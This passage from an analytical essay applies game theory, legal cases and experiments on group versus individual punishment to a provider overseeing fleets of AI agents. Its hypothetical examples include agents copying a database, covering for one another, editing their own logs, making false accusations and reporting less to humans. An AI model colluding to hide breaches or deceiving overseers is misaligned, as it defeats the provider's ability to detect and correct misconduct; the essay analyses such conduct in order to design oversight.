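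An inspector can therefore sometimes avoid punishing the whole group without watching individual members. But Fudenberg and colleagues' theorem keeps the number of players fixed as the players become more patient. It gives less reason to expect the same in a group of thousands, where one agent's effect on any shared measure may be almost undetectable.

### Strangers who cannot recognise one another

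In a large population, agents may not even know whom they have dealt with. Suppose the agents in a marketplace form random pairs in every round, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns more than 1 and the other earns less than 0. No agent can recognise a former partner or see what happens in other pairs, so a victim cannot retaliate against the agent that cheated it.

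*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. Each member cooperates until a partner defects, and then defects against everyone it meets, so defection spreads. In a population of 100, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, and nearly everyone is defecting after about nine rounds. A sufficiently patient agent will not defect first, because it would soon be surrounded by defectors.

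Each victim punishes strangers for something that another stranger did, so the group that suffers is the whole population. An agent that has just met its first defector might also prefer to keep cooperating rather than spread the punishment, because this would delay the collapse of cooperation for a few rounds. If every victim did that, the threat of punishment would deter defection much less.

One mistake can set off the same collapse as a deliberate breach. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* points out that classic models such as Kandori's leave out noise. If each of 100 agents defected by accident once in a thousand rounds, the first accident would come after about ten rounds on average. Defection would then spread to nearly everyone in about nine more rounds, and under the simplest version of the rule, cooperation would never return.

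Glenn Ellison dealt with much of this problem in 1994. In one version of his scheme, all the players see the same random number each round, and when it takes certain values, everyone forgives and starts cooperating again. Punishments then last long enough to deter cheating but not so long that victims refuse to take part in them. Sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation this way no matter how much a player gains by cheating or loses by being cheated. Ellison also showed that they can do this without the random number, and that his equilibria survive small rates of error. AI agents could easily be given a shared random number, but they would all have to follow the same rule about when to forgive.

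Kandori also showed that this mass punishment is unnecessary if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that the community updates systematically. The community can then achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. Others can refuse to cooperate with an agent that has a bad label and go on cooperating with everyone else. For software agents, labels would help only if an agent with a bad one could not return under a new name.

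### Finding the culprit or punishing everyone

Better information would avoid most of these losses, but collecting it costs something. Miceli compares the two approaches for a group of n members, exactly one of whom is guilty. Punishing the offender brings a benefit B, and punishing an innocent member costs society k. An investigation costs c and identifies the right member with probability p. Otherwise it leads to the punishment of someone innocent. The net benefits are:

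- individual sanction: pB − (1 − p)k − c
- collective punishment: B − (n − 1)k

Collective punishment needs no investigation, but it comes out ahead only if

k < [(1 − p)B + c] / (n − 2 + p).

Suppose one of ten AI agents has copied a database. Punishing the culprit is worth 100, and an investigation costs 10 and identifies the right agent 80% of the time; otherwise an innocent agent is punished. Suspending all ten without investigating is then better only if the harm to each innocent agent is less than about 3.4. If that harm is 5, the individual sanction yields 80 − 1 − 10 = 69, while collective punishment yields 100 − 45 = 55. If harm to innocent agents were ignored, collective punishment would yield 100 and the individual sanction 70.

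In Miceli's model, the investigator puts more effort into finding the offender when mistakes do more harm, and accepts a lower chance of success in larger groups, where investigating is harder. The model also allows for members handing over the offender when someone threatens the whole group. If they do so with probability q, the harm from punishing the innocent falls to (1 − q)(n − 1)k. In the example with a harm of 5 for each innocent agent, members would have to hand over the offender at least 31% of the time for collective punishment to do as well as the alternative.

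The formula uses the same B whether the purpose is deterrence, revenge or compensation, but the purpose matters. In 2007, Miceli and Kathleen Segerson separated deterrence from retribution in a fuller model. In that model, individual punishment is better if the goal is deterrence, but either individual or group punishment can be better if the main goal is retribution. This fits the example of the 50 accident-prone agents.

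Action logs, which are time-stamped records of each agent's commands and messages, should make individual sanctions more attractive by raising p and lowering c. Suppose good logs let the provider identify the copier 99% of the time at a cost of 1. Collective punishment would then be better only if suspending an innocent agent cost less than about 0.22, down from 3.4. These figures are invented and show only the direction of the effect. Its size would have to be measured, and probably varies a great deal with the kind of breach.

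A provider could read one log each period instead of all 50. It would pick an agent from the group at random, read its log, and fine it if it had broken the rule. The fine would have to be about 51 times the gain from cheating to deter a deliberate breach. But an agent that broke the rule only by accident would lose an average of 0.02 times that gain per period, the same as if the provider read all 50 logs, compared with 1.75 times under the group fine. The scheme works only if the agents or their operators can pay such a large fine and the logs are accurate.

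Logs are weaker evidence when several agents cause the harm together. A log may show which agent copied the database but not whether it acted on a misleading message from another agent. If three agents each made a harmless-looking change and the combination crashed a server, the provider could have a complete record and still not know whom to blame. Developers face a similar problem, called credit assignment, when they train a team of agents on one shared result. p is also lower when agents share an access key or can edit their own logs.

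Miceli treats the cost of detection as a fact about the available technology, but a provider can often influence that cost by choosing whether to issue separate keys and where to store the logs. If the provider saved money on both, Miceli's formula might later favour collective punishment only because the provider had made the culprit hard to find.

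## Group members policing one another, or covering up

The main argument for group sanctions is that a threat against everyone gives members a reason to act on what they know about each other. Members of a group often read each other's messages and use the same files, so they may notice a breach long before an outsider does. If one of ten agents copies a provider's database, for example, the other nine may know which one did it even when the provider does not. But they can also help to hide the breach.

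### Why a threatened group might police itself

A group sanction gives each member a reason to care how the others behave, which Heckathorn (1988) called a regulatory interest in *Collective Sanctions and the Creation of Prisoner's Dilemma Norms*. The legal scholar Richard Posner used a similar idea to explain why early societies made kin pay for each other's crimes. As Dillbary and Miceli recount it, people had so little privacy that they knew each other's business, and the threat of paying turned relatives into informers. Relatives also had a reason to restrain anyone who was likely to offend but too poor to pay. An AI agent that owns nothing is just as hard to fine, though its operator usually has assets.

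Daryl Levinson's 2003 article *Collective Sanctions* is one of a later group of works arguing that the threat of collective punishment leads group members to watch one another and take precautions before a breach, and to reveal who did it afterward. Dillbary and Miceli object that most of these works describe the benefits of such threats and neglect the costs.

The argument holds for a particular group only if a member can notice breaches, can do something about them, and saves more in fines than it spends on policing. Suppose one of the ten agents tries to copy the database in 20% of weeks. If it succeeds, the provider always finds out and suspends the whole group, which costs each agent 50 credits. Another agent can keep watch for 4 credits a week. It notices 80% of attempts and stops 75% of those it notices. Watching therefore prevents a suspension in 12% of weeks and saves the watcher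 6 credits a week on average. In general, watching pays if

a·s·e·F > c,

where a is the chance of an attempt, s the chance of noticing it, e the chance of stopping it once noticed, F the cost of the group sanction to one member, and c the cost of watching. If the watcher could stop only a third of the attempts it noticed, it would save about 2.7 credits and do better not to watch.

AI agents could easily fail the first two conditions. Instances with separate contexts may see nothing of each other's work, and an agent that does see a breach may only be able to refuse to help or tell someone. Control over membership also matters. Dillbary and Miceli cite research on cities that were collectively responsible for their merchants, which gave the merchants a strong incentive to form guilds, control who joined and left, and monitor one another. When unrelated operators put agents on the same platform,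 the agents can't control who joins or leaves.

A group that could police itself may still prefer one of Heckathorn's alternatives, which are passivity, in which members put up with the sanctions, and revolt. In the example, passivity costs each agent an average of 10 credits a week. If the ten agents share one watch equally, the cost falls to 4.4 credits, of which 4 come from suspensions the watcher fails to prevent. But if moving to a rival provider costs the equivalent of 3 credits a week, the agents will leave. Doubling the cost of a suspension would make leaving even more attractive, because policing would then cost 8.4 credits a week and leaving would still cost 3.

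### Leaving the watch to somebody else

Each of the nine agents gains 2 credits by watching if nobody else does. But it would gain 6 if another agent watched instead, so all nine would rather leave the job to somebody else. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose a second watcher adds nothing, and the agents cannot agree on who watches. In the equilibrium where all behave alike, each watches with a probability that makes watching and not watching equally good for the others. For nine agents, that probability is about 5%. The table shows how often nobody watches.

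| Possible watchers | Nobody watches, if watching saves an agent 6 credits | Nobody watches, if it saves 40 credits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 1% |
| 9 | 63% | 7% |
| 50 | 66% | 10% |

A heavier group sanction helps much more here than it did in Chen and colleagues' model, because it raises the value of watching for every member. But to make watching worth 40 credits, each agent would have to lose about 333 credits from a suspension. A rota would work with a smaller penalty, because the agent whose turn it is knows that nobody else will watch and so gains by watching. One operator could easily set up a rota for its own ten agents, while ten unrelated operators would first have to agree on one.

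Some members may enforce a rule on others while breaking it themselves. In the public goods game, an agent loses 7 credits by contributing. If it can spend 4 credits pressing three other agents to contribute, it receives 9 credits from their contributions, for a net gain of 5. A selfish agent with that much influence would keep its own credits and press the others.

A group fine widens the gap between what an agent loses by contributing and what it gains by pressing others to contribute. If the organiser charges every agent 2 credits for each free rider, the agent still loses 5 by contributing, but now gains 11 by pressing the other three. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcing rules was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in following them. He concluded that hypocrisy, or pressing others to contribute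 without contributing oneself, may play a crucial transitional role in starting collective action. If enough hypocrites press one another, they all end up contributing.

Enforcers may also gain a better reputation. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), cited by Kim and a co-author in *Sociological Science*, argue that onlookers consider enforcers more sincere than other people, even though enforcers are more likely to have broken the norm in private. A provider should therefore not assume that an agent that often reports others follows the rules itself.

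### Who watches the watchers?

A monitoring rota works only if the agent on duty actually watches the others. *Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (Levine and Modica, 2016) models a group whose members also check whether the others have done their monitoring. The model is theoretical and describes a group that sets its own rules, such as a lobby or a union, with no outside authority threatening it.

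The members first play a game such as the public goods game once. A round of audits may follow, in which each member checks whether the neighbour on one side contributed, and punishes that neighbour if the evidence suggests it didn't. In any later round, each member checks whether its neighbour carried out the previous audit. Nobody knows which round will be the last. If they did, nobody would audit in that round, since no later audit could catch them skipping it. Nobody would then have a reason to audit in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

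In the ten-agent public goods game, where free riding gains an agent 7 credits, suppose each punishment costs the punished agent 20. The evidence looks bad 90% of the time if an agent failed in its duty, and 10% of the time if it did not. Free riding therefore raises an agent's expected punishment by 16 credits if an audit takes place. To deter free riding, the first round of audits must have at least a 7/16, or about 44%, chance of taking place. If an audit costs 4 credits, each further round must have at least a 4/16, or 25%, chance of taking place.

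At these minimum probabilities, each agent loses an average of 3.5 credits to the scheme, including punishments for agents that did nothing wrong. That leaves each agent with an average of 26.5 credits, compared with 10 if nobody contributes.

The scheme fails if a skipped audit is hard to detect. If the evidence looked bad only 30% of the time after a skipped audit, skipping would raise the expected punishment by 4 credits, exactly the cost of the audit. The rounds would then have to go on forever. An AI agent's audit should therefore leave a record that another agent can check, such as a list of the files it examined.

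Group size matters little in this model because each member audits only one neighbour. With the same figures, the cost per agent stays below 5 credits however large the group becomes. Levine and Modica compare farm subsidies in Canada and the European Union. In 2010 these were 16% of the value of farm output in Canada and 20% in the EU, although the EU was more than ten times Canada's size. That fits the idea that large lobbies can discipline their members, but two percentages cannot show how either lobby disciplined its own.

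The group must also be unable to reverse its decision easily. Like Rasmusen's team members after a shortfall, the agents would all rather cancel the audits once they have contributed. Levine and Modica therefore assume that a new meeting is costly, and give the extreme example of members who smash their phones after the first one. In the ten-agent example, another meeting would have to cost each agent at least 3.5 credits. AI agents can usually confer for much less, so they would need an audit rule that they cannot switch off, or an outside authority that insists on the audits.

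Members can use the same audits to enforce any rule they like, so a group that punishes free riders this way could also punish informers.

### When silence pays

Suppose an agent sees the copier commit a breach, and the provider suspends the whole group whenever it learns of one. Each member loses F if the group is suspended. Without a report, the provider would find out with probability p. A witness who reports loses a further r, perhaps because other agents retaliate. The witness expects to lose pF if it stays silent and F + r if it reports. Since p cannot be more than 1, the witness never does better by reporting. Unless p is 1, a heavier sanction strengthens the incentive to stay silent, because it increases the loss from reporting by more than the expected loss from silence.

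Exempting groups that report can reverse this. If a group that reports pays only a reduced penalty E, a witness does better to report when

pF > E + r.

In the table, a suspension costs 50 credits, reporting costs 5, and the provider has a 30% chance of finding out without help.

| Penalty per member after a report | Cost to a witness that reports | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (no exemption) | 55 | 15 |
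| 20 (partial exemption) | 25 | 15 |
| 0 (full exemption) | 5 | 15 |

A partial exemption works here only if it cuts the penalty below 10 credits. Even a full exemption fails if the provider has less than a 10% chance of discovering the breach without a report, so the provider cannot rely on reports alone. The Statute of Winchester and the Wolong forest scheme both included exemptions of this kind.

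A full exemption can also give members less reason to prevent breaches. In the earlier example, watching cost 4 credits a week. If copying happens in 20% of weeks and a witness always sees it, waiting and then reporting costs that witness an average of 1 credit a week, so it would rather let the copying happen. Deterrence then depends mainly on what the provider does to the copier after the report.

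Because a single report spares the whole group, its members again face a volunteer's dilemma. If nine agents all know who the copier is and each decides independently, then in the equilibrium where each reports with the same probability, all nine stay silent about 29% of the time. The provider could exempt only the first agent to report, which would give each witness a reason to hurry. But it would then suspend the other members, including any that knew nothing. Either exemption also rewards accusing an innocent agent, and AI agents can make false reports. The provider also can't assume that agents will keep reporting, since reports to humans fell among the AI agents in *Avalon-M1*.

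### The surgical team that would not talk

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a California court used shared liability to overcome a group's silence. A patient was injured during an operation, and the people in the operating room presumably knew who had caused the injury but would not testify against each other. Normally the patient would have lost for lack of proof, but the court allowed him to collect from several of the medical staff jointly.

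According to Miceli, this kind of liability may lead somebody to name the culprit, and if nobody does, all the members are guilty of harbouring that person. The second point again relies on shared blame, and it applies only to members who know something. For example, a nurse who was out of the room at the crucial moment has nothing to reveal.

Levmore (1995), in *Gomorrah to Ybarra and More*, asked why the court did not threaten the staff with damages greater than the harm. In his example, as Miceli reports it, the harm is $500 and the court threatens each person in the room with damages of $600. The culprit can save $100 by confessing and paying $500. The others have even more reason to speak, because each avoids the full $600.

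Ordinary shared liability creates a much weaker incentive. If five people split the $500, a culprit who stays silent pays $100 instead of $500 and so saves $400. The other four lose $400 in total, so the culprit saves exactly enough to compensate them for their silence. Any reluctance to testify against a colleague would then keep them quiet. If each of the five must pay $600 when nobody confesses, silence costs them $3,000 in total, while a confession costs only $500.

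Levmore saw two problems with the larger threat. If nobody talks, four innocent people pay $2,400 between them. The culprit may also expect that society would not tolerate such a penalty. If the culprit thinks the court will otherwise charge each member $100, confessing is cheaper only when the chance that the court carries out its threat is above 80%.

*The Case Against Collective Liability* (Dillbary, 2021) concludes, contrary to the usual argument, that collective liability can weaken the incentive to monitor and take precautions, and can lead people who know the culprit to keep quiet, lie, or plot with others to lie. Its examples of such liability include surgical teams jointly liable for a misplaced sponge and families evicted because one person was involved with drugs.

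Shared liability can even encourage the original wrong. Suppose several agents can each gain 30 credits from an act that does 100 credits of harm in total, however many take part. One agent acting alone would pay 100 and lose 70 overall. If five act together and split the bill, each pays 20 and comes out 10 ahead. *Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) found this kind of behaviour in laboratory experiments with more than 200 people, some of whom had an incentive to act with as many other wrongdoers as possible. Suspending the whole group would not create this incentive, because each agent would serve the full suspension however many took part.

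### Norms against contributing

Members can also pressure one another not to cooperate. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006) reports computer simulations of groups whose members receive rewards for contributing to a collective good. In many conditions, peer influence encouraged members to contribute. But when the rewards were rival, so that one member's gain reduced another's, members could develop norms that discouraged contributing.

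Suppose three of the ten agents contribute, and the organiser adds a prize of 60 credits that all contributors share. Each contributor ends with 29 credits, including 20 from the prize. If a fourth agent contributes, everyone receives 3 more credits from the pool, but each contributor's share of the prize falls to 15. The original three now end with 27 credits each, so they would rather keep the fourth out, even though its contribution would benefit the group. If the organiser instead paid every contributor a fixed 15 credits, the original three would welcome the fourth.

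A cohesive group, in which members strongly influence one another, enforces a harmful norm more effectively. *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* (2008), a mathematical follow-up, confirms that the usual effects of cohesion and second-order free riding may then be reversed, so that members can help the group by neglecting to enforce the norm.

Every member gains when the group avoids a sanction, so a group sanction gives members no reason to stop others from cooperating. However, it may give them all a reason to hide a breach. If a provider also ranked the ten agents and gave the best one extra work, it would make them rivals. An agent might then gain by letting a competitor fail, or by accusing it.

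### Two ways for groups to keep the peace

When an agent cheats a member of another group, either group could respond. In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin modelled two ways ethnic groups might cooperate despite such incidents. In a spiral equilibrium, a dispute between two individuals quickly spreads to both groups, and people behave well because they fear this. In an in-group policing equilibrium, the victim's group ignores the offence because it correctly expects the offender's own group to identify and punish the offender. Fearon and Laitin found examples suggesting that both occur in practice.

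Suppose two rival operators each run a fleet of 50 AI agents. Every agent makes one deal per round, worth 1 credit to each side, and 20% of deals are with the other fleet. An agent can gain 4 extra credits by cheating its partner.

Under the spiral, the two fleets stop dealing with each other after an offence. The cheater loses only 0.2 credits per round, so the boycott has to last at least 21 rounds to deter cheating. All 100 agents then lose 4.2 credits each, or 420 in total. Under in-group policing, the cheater's own fleet refuses to deal with it. The cheater loses 0.8 credits per round, so six rounds are enough. It loses 4.8 credits in total, and its usual partners lose another 4.8 between them.

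Self-interest alone does not determine which of the two arrangements agents adopt, because under either one an agent does best to follow the rule it expects the others to follow. Past behaviour and explicit agreements can shape those expectations. What agents can find out also limits the choice. A spiral only requires victims to recognise which fleet cheated them. In-group policing requires the cheater's fleet to learn what was done to an outsider and which member did it, and the victims must trust that fleet to act.

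In-group policing handles accidental cheating better than the spiral does. If each agent cheated by mistake once in a thousand deals, an offence between the fleets would happen about once every 50 rounds of peace. Under the spiral, the fleets would boycott each other about 30% of the time. Under in-group policing, an accident would exclude only one agent for six rounds.

In-group policing becomes harder when members mostly deal with outsiders. If 80% of deals were between the fleets, exclusion by its own fleet would cost a cheater only 0.2 credits per round and would have to last 21 rounds to deter cheating. An operator has an advantage over an ethnic group because it can shut down its own agent. But it may not want to if it profits from the cheating, and it may hide the logs that would identify the cheater.

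Two operators could agree that each will stop its own cheaters within a fixed time and show the other the relevant logs. Each would boycott the other's whole fleet only if the other failed to do this. The boycott would still hurt innocent agents, but it would give the operator a reason to stop protecting the cheater.

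## What experiments with people found

Experiments on group fines have produced conflicting results. In one, the fine made almost no difference to how much people contributed. In several others it cut lying by about 40%, and in another it made lying worse. The size of the fines explains some of the conflict, and so does what group members could see and what they expected of one another.

### A fine too small to deter

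*Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) makes the most direct comparison of group and individual fines. The 108 subjects, all Columbia University students, played a 15-round public goods game in fixed groups of three. In each round, they received 20 tokens apiece and chose how many to put into a common pool, which paid every member half a token for each token in it. A computer then checked the group with a probability of one in three. Anyone who contributed fewer than 11 tokens broke the rule.

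The individual fine took 7 tokens from each offender, and the group fine took 7 tokens from each of the three members if at least one of them was an offender. Members of some groups could also punish one another afterwards, spending 1 token for every 2 they took away.

| | Average contribution, individual fine | Average contribution, group fine | In breach, individual fine | In breach, group fine |
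|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peer punishment | 8.20 | 8.06 | 47% | 51% |
| Peer punishment | 11.35 | 10.03 | 31% | 36% |

The group fine did no better than the individual one, and with peer punishment it did slightly worse. Only the difference between 11.35 and 10.03 was statistically significant, and that evidence is weaker than it looks because the test treated 855 decisions as independent when they came from 19 groups whose members had been reacting to one another for 15 rounds. The group fine had no significant effect in a simple regression that allowed for repeated decisions by the same person.

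These results do not show that group fines cannot deter, because both fines were too small to deter a purely selfish player. A player who contributed 11 tokens got 5.5 back, so complying cost 5.5 tokens. Not complying cost an average of only 2.3 tokens, because the fine was 7 tokens and players were checked a third of the time. At that rate, the fine would have had to exceed 16.5 tokens, and the group version would still have deterred only players who expected both partners to comply.

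The experiment does test whether a group fine changes behaviour for other reasons. Free riders might feel bad about getting their partners fined, or contributors might give up after paying for somebody else's breach. Chapkovski considered both possibilities beforehand, and the results fit either explanation: the two effects cancelled out, or both were weak.

The groups with peer punishment also offer a small test of the theory of peer policing. Members could take up to 20 tokens from a partner, easily enough to make free riding unprofitable. The group fine gave them an extra reason to punish, since a lone offender cost each of them an average of 2.3 tokens in fines, in addition to their loss from the smaller pool. Contributions did not rise, but 2.3 tokens is a modest incentive. The experiment also left out the main practical reason for fining a group, because the computer already knew who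 the offenders were.

Chapkovski also found a large difference between the sexes in the groups with peer punishment. Men contributed an average of 14.7 tokens under the group fine and 10.0 under the individual one, while women contributed 8.1 and 12.0. These averages imply that only eight men played under the group fine and ten under the individual one, so a few unusually cooperative groups could have produced the pattern. It did not appear without peer punishment, and Chapkovski had not set out to look for it, so a larger experiment would need to test it.

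### Agreeing to the fine in advance

A larger fine worked much better when group members could commit to it beforehand. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023) had 316 people play in groups of four for 50 rounds. Each player either contributed all of a 20-token endowment or kept it. Contributing cost a player a net 10 tokens. The group punishment cost every member 20, enough to deter a player from keeping the endowment if they expected the others to contribute.

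Players always saw the total contribution, but their information about each individual was right only 60% of the time. In some groups, members decided whether to punish after seeing the results. In others, they decided before anyone contributed, and the punishment was then automatic. The table shows how many players contributed in the last ten rounds, after they had time to learn the game.

| | Decision after the results | Commitment in advance |
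|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | 29% | 50% |
| Group punishment | 30% | 62–66% |

The paper's regressions give slightly different figures for the last cell. Without punishment, 34% contributed, so group punishment increased contributions only when the members had committed in advance to carrying it out. This fits Rasmusen's point that a team will want to cancel its own penalty once the work is done.

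Groups that chose the punishment may have been more cooperative to begin with. Duell and colleagues could check this because all four members voted in each round, and the computer carried out the choice of one member picked at random. Among groups with two votes in favour, 76% of players contributed when the punishment was in force and 43% when it was not. With three votes, the figures were 92% and 56%. With one vote, they were 55% and 44%, a difference that could easily be chance, and players earned slightly less with the punishment. A group fine therefore raised contributions most in groups that were already fairly willing to have one, much as the tipping points in Chen and colleagues' model would suggest.

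Over the first 25 rounds, players who could commit to group punishment earned about 4 tokens a round less than players with no punishment at all. In the last ten rounds, they earned about 3 more a round, though the evidence for that gain is weaker.

Duell and colleagues attribute the success to the combination of commitment and collective punishment, and argue that taking part in the decision made the punishment more legitimate. But they had no groups in which an outsider imposed an automatic fine, so we can't tell from their results how much of the effect came from the members' consent and how much from knowing that the punishment would happen. A provider that writes a group suspension into its terms of service would make the punishment certain without getting the members' consent.

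In an earlier experiment, from 2007, Eric Dickson let one randomly chosen member of each group of five punish the other four collectively. Chapkovski reports that the threat raised contributions only slightly and briefly when the chosen member earned more from a larger pool. Accounts differ on what happened when the chosen member wanted a smaller pool. Chapkovski reports that cooperation fell, whereas *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task* reports that the punishment provoked people into contributing more. Because of this disagreement, it would be unwise to rely on the experiment as evidence of defiance.

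### Penalties by lot

Some experiments penalised members at random instead of all at once. In *Blind justice* (Fatas, Morales and Ubeda, 2010), each team member chose an effort level that nobody else could observe. Every round, each member risked losing their whole share of the joint profit, and the risk was higher when the team performed worse. A member's own effort affected their risk only through the team's performance.

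Suppose four people each have 10 credits, the organiser triples whatever they put in the pool and divides it equally, and a lottery lets each member keep their share with a probability equal to the fraction of the group's credits contributed. If all four contribute everything, each gets 30. If one keeps the 10 credits, that person has a 75% chance of a 22.5-credit share and ends with about 27 on average, compared with 32.5 without the lottery. The lottery makes contributing worthwhile only if the others contribute, since a lone contributor would average about 2 credits instead of 10.

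Cooperation rose significantly in the experiment but stayed well below the maximum. Fatas and colleagues think the increase came from emotional reactions to being punished. Chapkovski suggests that the rule itself made cooperating rational. Both explanations could be true. The lottery gives little reason to expect the same effect from a small fine.

Alpízar and colleagues had coffee-mill managers and students play two versions of the game, one with a joint fine on both firms and one in which only one firm, chosen by lot, paid. The expected payoffs were identical. Between 33% and 68% of pairs reached a stable outcome, depending on the round, and among students there was no detectable difference between the joint fine and the random one. This gives some support for treating a lottery as a scaled-down group fine, at least with two players and small stakes. When pairs missed the stable outcomes,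 managers tended to clean up too much and students too little, so results from students may understate how far real businesses would comply.

### Lying when nobody can be identified

Psychologists have also tested group penalties in situations where nobody can tell who broke the rule. In the Mind Game, a participant privately writes down a number, and a computer then displays one at random. Participants earn money if they say the numbers match. Nobody can prove that a particular participant lied, but the experimenter knows how often real matches occur. If 10% of people should have a match and 28% claim one, about 20% of those without a match must have lied.

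Schild's *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* reports that the threat of collective punishment reduced dishonesty by roughly 40% across four experiments. Schild considers this similar to the effect of individual punishment in other studies. The experiments were part of a larger project, *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*, which included 11,020 people in three countries. People who scored low on honesty lied more overall, but the threat affected them about as much as it did everyone else. More emotional people responded more strongly to the threat, possibly because they worried about the harm to others.

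A later experiment casts doubt on how much of this is due to punishment. In *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues assigned 1,556 online participants to play the Mind Game under one of three conditions. In the first, there was no punishment. In the second, everyone in a group was penalized if the group's dishonesty passed a threshold, but the penalty was smaller than what an individual gained by lying. In the third, there was no penalty, but the experimenters told participants the maximum acceptable level of dishonesty, which was the same as the threshold.

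The group penalty reduced lying. It also made participants regard lying as less appropriate and expect less of it from others, and people who expected less dishonesty were more honest. But simply stating the standard changed those attitudes about as much and reduced lying more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the penalty partly undermined the message that lying is wrong by encouraging people to calculate whether it was worthwhile.

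In the other experiments too, a group fine that worked better than no intervention may have done so by announcing the rule, and an experimenter can find out only by testing the announcement alone. However, Xiao and colleagues' result applies to a penalty that was too weak to deter, and a heavy one might have an effect that a message cannot.

A group fine backfired in a classroom in Israel. In the experiment reported in *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task*, 49 economics students each rolled a die in private and were promised 10 shekels for each dot they reported. Honest reports would have averaged about 3.5, but the students' reports averaged 4.18. The experimenters told them that many had cheated, cancelled the payments and ran the task again. This time, if the average exceeded 3.5, everybody except those who reported a 1 would lose the difference. The average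 rose to 5.02, and the share of students claiming a six rose from 30% to 55%.

A second class of 57 students followed the same procedure without the threat, and its average barely changed, from 4.21 to 4.35. The payoffs help explain why the two classes differed. Exaggerating by one dot earned a student 10 shekels but raised their own fine by only about 0.2 shekels, because the effect was spread across the class. Students who expected their classmates to lie could also make up for the fine by lying themselves. With the actual fine of 15.2 shekels, a student who honestly reported a three took home 14.8 shekels, and one who claimed a six took home 44.8.

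Each condition was a single room of students, so other differences between the two rooms might explain part of the result. But unlike the Mind Game players, the students had also just learned that many of them had cheated, so they probably expected a fine whatever they did. If that explains the result, a provider that announces widespread cheating and then threatens the whole group may give honest members a reason to cheat too.

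In a tax game, by contrast, group punishment worked better than individual punishment. In *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty*, Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) studied 702 people in Britain who declared income over five rounds. A 30% risk of an audit raised compliance by 14.2 percentage points. Punishing all three members of a group raised it by 5.6 points more than punishing only the offender, which is a small effect. A reviewer of an early plan for the study noted, in comments published with Rahal's *A slap on the wrist, for whom?* (2025), that group punishment also increased each member's risk of a fine. If three evaders in a group each faced a separate 30% risk of an audit, there would be a 66% chance that at least one was caught. The researchers revised the plan before collecting data, so this higher risk may not explain the final result.

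### Do people think it is fair?

Most of Chapkovski's participants called the group fine unfair. People who rated their sanctions as fairer also contributed more, and Chapkovski thinks this sense of unfairness was a key reason the group fine did not work. But participants gave their ratings after playing. Those who had paid several fines for other people's breaches had good reason both to contribute less and to resent the rule, so low cooperation may have caused the bad ratings as much as the sense of unfairness lowered cooperation.

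*Why we sometimes punish the innocent* (Pereira and van Prooijen, 2018) also found that people are more willing to punish a whole group for the offences of a few when its members seem to form a single unit. Schild describes surveys in which Danes said whether the government should tighten pandemic restrictions for everyone if some citizens broke the rules. Support was higher among people who obeyed the rules and worried about the consequences for society, but also among those more inclined to put their own interests ahead of other people's.

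Group penalties reduced lying in several of these experiments, so people evidently can comply even when they feel the penalties are unfair. That feeling may matter more over time, because contributors who are repeatedly penalized for someone else's breach can stop contributing. They have no chance to do so in a game played once.

### Taking joint liability away from real borrowers

The best field experiments on holding a group responsible for its members studied small loans in the Philippines. For *Group versus Individual Liability* (2009), Giné and Karlan worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, which lent to women who ran small businesses. First loans were worth roughly $18 to $90. Borrowers belonged to groups of five, and if one failed to repay, the other four had to cover the debt. If they could not, the duty passed to everyone in the local lending centre. This is liability for a debt rather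 than a punishment, but it gives borrowers the same reason to watch one another as collective punishment would.

In the first trial, the bank removed group liability from a randomly chosen half of its 169 centres on the island of Leyte. The borrowers had already joined under group liability, so the trial tested whether it made existing clients more likely to repay, separately from whether it kept out risky borrowers. After three years, Giné and Karlan found no increase in default. Borrowers in the converted centres monitored each other's loans less, but this apparently did not harm the bank.

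In the second trial, which covered new areas, the researchers randomly assigned 68 communities to group liability, individual liability, or group liability that became individual after the first loan. Two years later, repayment did not differ significantly among the three. But loan officers had opened fewer centres under individual liability because they were unwilling to lend in some villages without guarantors. If those villages were the riskier ones, this could have hidden some benefit of group liability.

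Group liability also had drawbacks. *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines*, a summary by J-PAL, a research organisation that specialises in randomised trials, reports that centres converted to individual liability were 13.7 percentage points, or 37%, less likely to dissolve. These figures imply that about 37% of the centres with group liability dissolved, compared with 23% of the converted centres. The converted centres also attracted more new clients, but with smaller loans, so the bank's overall profit did not change.

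Two features of the trials make it hard to conclude that group liability never helps. All the centres kept holding weekly meetings, where borrowers could still see who was paying, and loan officers could decide how strictly to enforce group liability. Borrowers with weak social ties were also more likely to have trouble repaying after the change from group liability than similar borrowers who stayed under it. Formal liability may have mattered mainly where neighbours had little informal influence over each other.

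### What the members could see, and what the fine could do

In the table, a fine counts as large enough to deter if a selfish member who expects the others to comply would lose more from it than they would gain by breaking the rule.

| Experiment | Could members observe and influence one another? | Was the fine large enough to deter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapkovski, no peer punishment | Hardly | No | Group and individual fines did equally well |
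| Chapkovski, peer punishment | Yes | No | Group fine did no better, possibly worse |
| Duell and colleagues, commitment in advance | Hardly | Yes | Contributions rose from 34% to over 60% |
| Alpízar and colleagues | Partly | Yes | 33–68% of pairs reached a stable outcome |
| Fatas and colleagues | No | Probably, at high effort | Cooperation rose, but not to the maximum |
| Xiao and colleagues | No | No | Lying fell, but a message alone did more |
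| *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task* | No | No | Lying rose |
| Giné and Karlan | Yes | Unclear | Removing group liability did not raise default |

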